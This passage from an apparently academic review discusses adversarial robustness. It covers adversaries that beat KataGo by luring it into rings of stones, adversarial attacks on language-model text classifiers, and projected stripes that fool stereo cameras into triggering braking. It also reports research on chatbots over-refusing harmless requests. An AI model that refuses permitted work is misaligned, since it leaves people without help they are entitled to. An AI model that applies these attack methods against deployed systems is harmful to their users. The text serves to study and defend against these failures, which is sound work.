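Pal and colleagues and Nakkiran take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Elsayed and colleagues are more cautious, saying that this would follow if the brain were known to resist adversarial attacks.

No one has yet measured how well the brain resists adversarial images designed specifically against it, because every experiment so far has used images computed on neural networks. A direct attack on a person might succeed far more often. Network defences tested only with attacks transferred from other networks often looked strong until someone attacked them directly.

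The argument also depends on the definition of an error. If people's answers determine the true label, people are never wrong and so are perfectly robust by definition. This definition is close to the exact-in-the-ball measure with human judgement as the truth. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues uses the constant-in-the-ball measure, which counts any change of answer as an error. By that measure, people fail on some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and on most of the photographs that Gaziv and colleagues altered.

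Human accuracy may also be too low for the conflict to appear, as Tsipras and colleagues suggested. In the earlier example with p = 0.95, a person could correctly label 95% of unaltered images and 90% of attacked ones without contradicting Theorem 2.1. Human vision is therefore not evidence that a classifier can match the standard accuracy of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and also have high robust accuracy.

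A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. People can still easily recognize the class after most changes of 8/255, and the strongest effects on people have required much larger changes. Some classifier with roughly human accuracy is therefore probably considerably more robust at 8/255 than today's best networks, though this is unproven.

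## Adversarial training in Go programs, language models and physical systems

The theorems about accuracy and robustness mostly concern small changes to an input whose correct label is known. Programs that play board games, classify text or measure distances face attackers with different powers. If adversarial training has the same problems in these programs, the geometry of small pixel changes can't be the only cause.

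### New adversaries against a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. An attacker can make any legal move and has no perturbation budget to stay within. The rules determine who wins, so the two definitions of adversarial error can't give different results. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues has no counterpart in Go, because a perfect player never loses from a winning position against any opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go partly because it has no fundamental trade-off of this kind.

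They studied KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. KataGo learns by playing itself. It plays better when it examines more positions ("visits") per move. It is far stronger than any person, yet an earlier adversary program had beaten it in 97% of games. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Amateurs can avoid this trap almost every time and beat the adversary, which is otherwise a very weak player.

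Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Hand-written positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The team alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. In its own training, KataGo played 18% of games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
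- **A vision transformer.** KataGo's convolutional network builds its judgements from local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The team trained a transformer from scratch to replace it.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table compares training computation, including the computation used to train the earlier adversaries that the new ones started from.

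| Defence | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate, 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467% is so high because the transformer's training was short and the adversary started from a predecessor that had taken a lot of computation to train. The adversary's additional training took less computation than the transformer's training.

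Every defence worked against the attack it was built for. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but a new one exploited an unrelated weakness that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. That adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary and from a newer ring-building one to the training data, and their win rates against the May 2024 network fell to 0% and 3%. Another ring-building adversary then won 75% of games. The ring attacks all look alike to a person and can be countered the same way, but KataGo did not learn a defence that covered them all.

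The nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat. Two adversaries trained without access to the intermediate versions won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but about 5% at 4,096 visits. Only the adversary that had evolved through all nine rounds still won often at high visit counts.

A fixed set of old attackers would have made all three defences look much better, as happened with many image defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a similar problem with other agents that learn by trial and error. It tested six defences against the same 432 attackers, and the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

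### The cost in playing strength

After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo's estimated Elo rating at 4,096 visits was 5,017, 107 points below that of the undefended network, which won 66% of the games between them. The highest rating any person had reached was 3,877, so the defended program was still far above human level.

The 107-point loss cannot be attributed purely to the gain in robustness. During the extra training, Tseng and colleagues also used only one set of rules and switched off several of KataGo's usual practice settings, such as handicap games. Either change could have weakened KataGo.

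A preliminary experiment gives more direct evidence of a conflict. The team trained KataGo on different mixtures of ordinary games and games against the adversary. With 80% ordinary data or less, KataGo often lost much of its general strength. With 95% or more, it was slower to learn to beat the adversary. Choosing the mixture is therefore like choosing λ in TRADES. But perfect play would be both strong and robust, so this conflict comes from limited training or a limited network rather than from the game.

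The other defences give less evidence of how much a defence weakens ordinary play. KataGo kept improving while it trained on hand-written positions, but there was no otherwise identical network trained without them, so a small loss of strength could have gone unnoticed. The transformer needed 65,536 visits to reach about the rating that the December 2023 network reached with 64, but it had received only about a sixtieth as much training computation.

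A later design improved both strength and robustness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Against four KataGo networks, their program won 60.9% of games, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional one. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. KataGo's earlier defences also passed this kind of test, so the gain may not hold against an adversary trained to beat the new design.

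### Text classifiers that kept their accuracy

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers and trained them adversarially. The models, from two families, had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Their tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the ordinary data.

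Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or rose, while robustness improved quickly. The team measured accuracy on 500 examples, so they could have missed a loss of a point or two. A loss as large as the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 would have been visible.

The threat model may explain the difference. The attacker could add text but not change the original words, so a classifier can learn to ignore the added text and still use all the evidence in the original. In Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker reverses some of the evidence, so a robust classifier has to ignore some of it.

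Size alone did not make models reliably robust. Without adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They also kept more of their robustness when the threat model changed slightly, though no model reliably kept its robustness under larger changes.

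At each model size tested, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling the attacker's own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. That would require the trend to continue beyond those sizes.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Training a chatbot to reject malicious requests can also make it reject harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Experiments with classifiers don't measure this loss of usefulness.

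*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) traces over-refusal to harmless requests that resemble malicious ones. The model's internal representations of these requests lie in the border region between the two groups, so training that pushes malicious requests towards refusal also pushes some harmless ones the same way. The paper proposes giving less weight to the malicious examples that most resemble harmless ones. Robust Alignment similarly weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary. Even so, the over-refusal paper concludes from its comparisons that combining strong rejection of adversarial requests with low over-refusal remains hard.

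*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 finished models, seems to be evidence against a strict trade-off. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03, where a strict trade-off would make it strongly negative. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and several complied with almost no harmful ones. One of these, Llama-3-8B, complied with 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones.

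The near-zero correlation is weak evidence against a trade-off. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41. The models also differ in their data and training, so comparing across them could hide a trade-off within each one. A direct test would be to train the same chatbot with and without adversarial examples, then measure each version's general ability and how often it refuses harmless requests.

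### Limited coverage of possible inputs

Go programs and text classifiers most clearly resemble image classifiers in that their robustness to familiar attacks carries over poorly to new kinds. The loss of ordinary performance is less consistent. It was modest in Go and absent from most of the text experiments.

One explanation for the poor transfer is that training covers too few of the possible inputs. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain positions. Ju and colleagues' result suggests that self-play isn't essential to the weakness. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, and the attack still had a 70.4% chance of success. But large rings are probably rare in human games too, so limited coverage could explain the weakness in both cases.

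The new adversaries won with their characteristic attacks only on boards of at least 11 by 11. KataGo's developer believes the program has already learned most of the best opening lines on an 8-by-8 board. This fits the idea that weaknesses disappear when training can cover most of the game. But the adversaries trained little on small boards and might have found attacks there with more training.

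The training attacks were also much less varied than those for images. PGD training on CIFAR-10 computes a new attack on every image in every pass. KataGo was trained against nine successive adversaries, and training them took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. The outcome resembles the failure of the image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. Generating varied adversaries with less computation, as Tseng and colleagues recommend, might therefore make Go programs much more robust.

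The theorems about scarce data describe particular versions of limited coverage. Limited coverage alone doesn't explain why robust training should lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. To have that effect, the training must also use up a limited resource, such as network capacity, or push the model towards a worse rule for cases it has not seen, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' linear example.

### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

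In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) described a failure that looks similar but has a different origin. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras placed side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for nearer objects:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between cameras}}{\text{shift}}.$$

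If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other. It could then find a shift of 30 pixels, which would put the object at 10 metres, or a shift of 10 pixels, which would put it at 30 metres.

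A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger automatic braking. The pattern was plainly visible, so a perturbation budget such as 8/255 does not describe this attack. Ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error.

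The error also affected traditional algorithms that calculate depth without a trained model, so neither limited training data nor learned non-robust features can be its root cause. The ambiguity comes from matching the two images, and specialists already knew of it. *DepthVanish* (2025), for instance, lists repetitive areas among the known difficulties of stereo vision.

Rampazzi's team changed the depth calculation instead of just training on more striped examples. For traditional algorithms, new software recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. For AI systems, the team modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. The University of Florida announcement includes no figures for accuracy on ordinary scenes before and after these changes, so it is unclear whether this kind of robustness reduces that accuracy.
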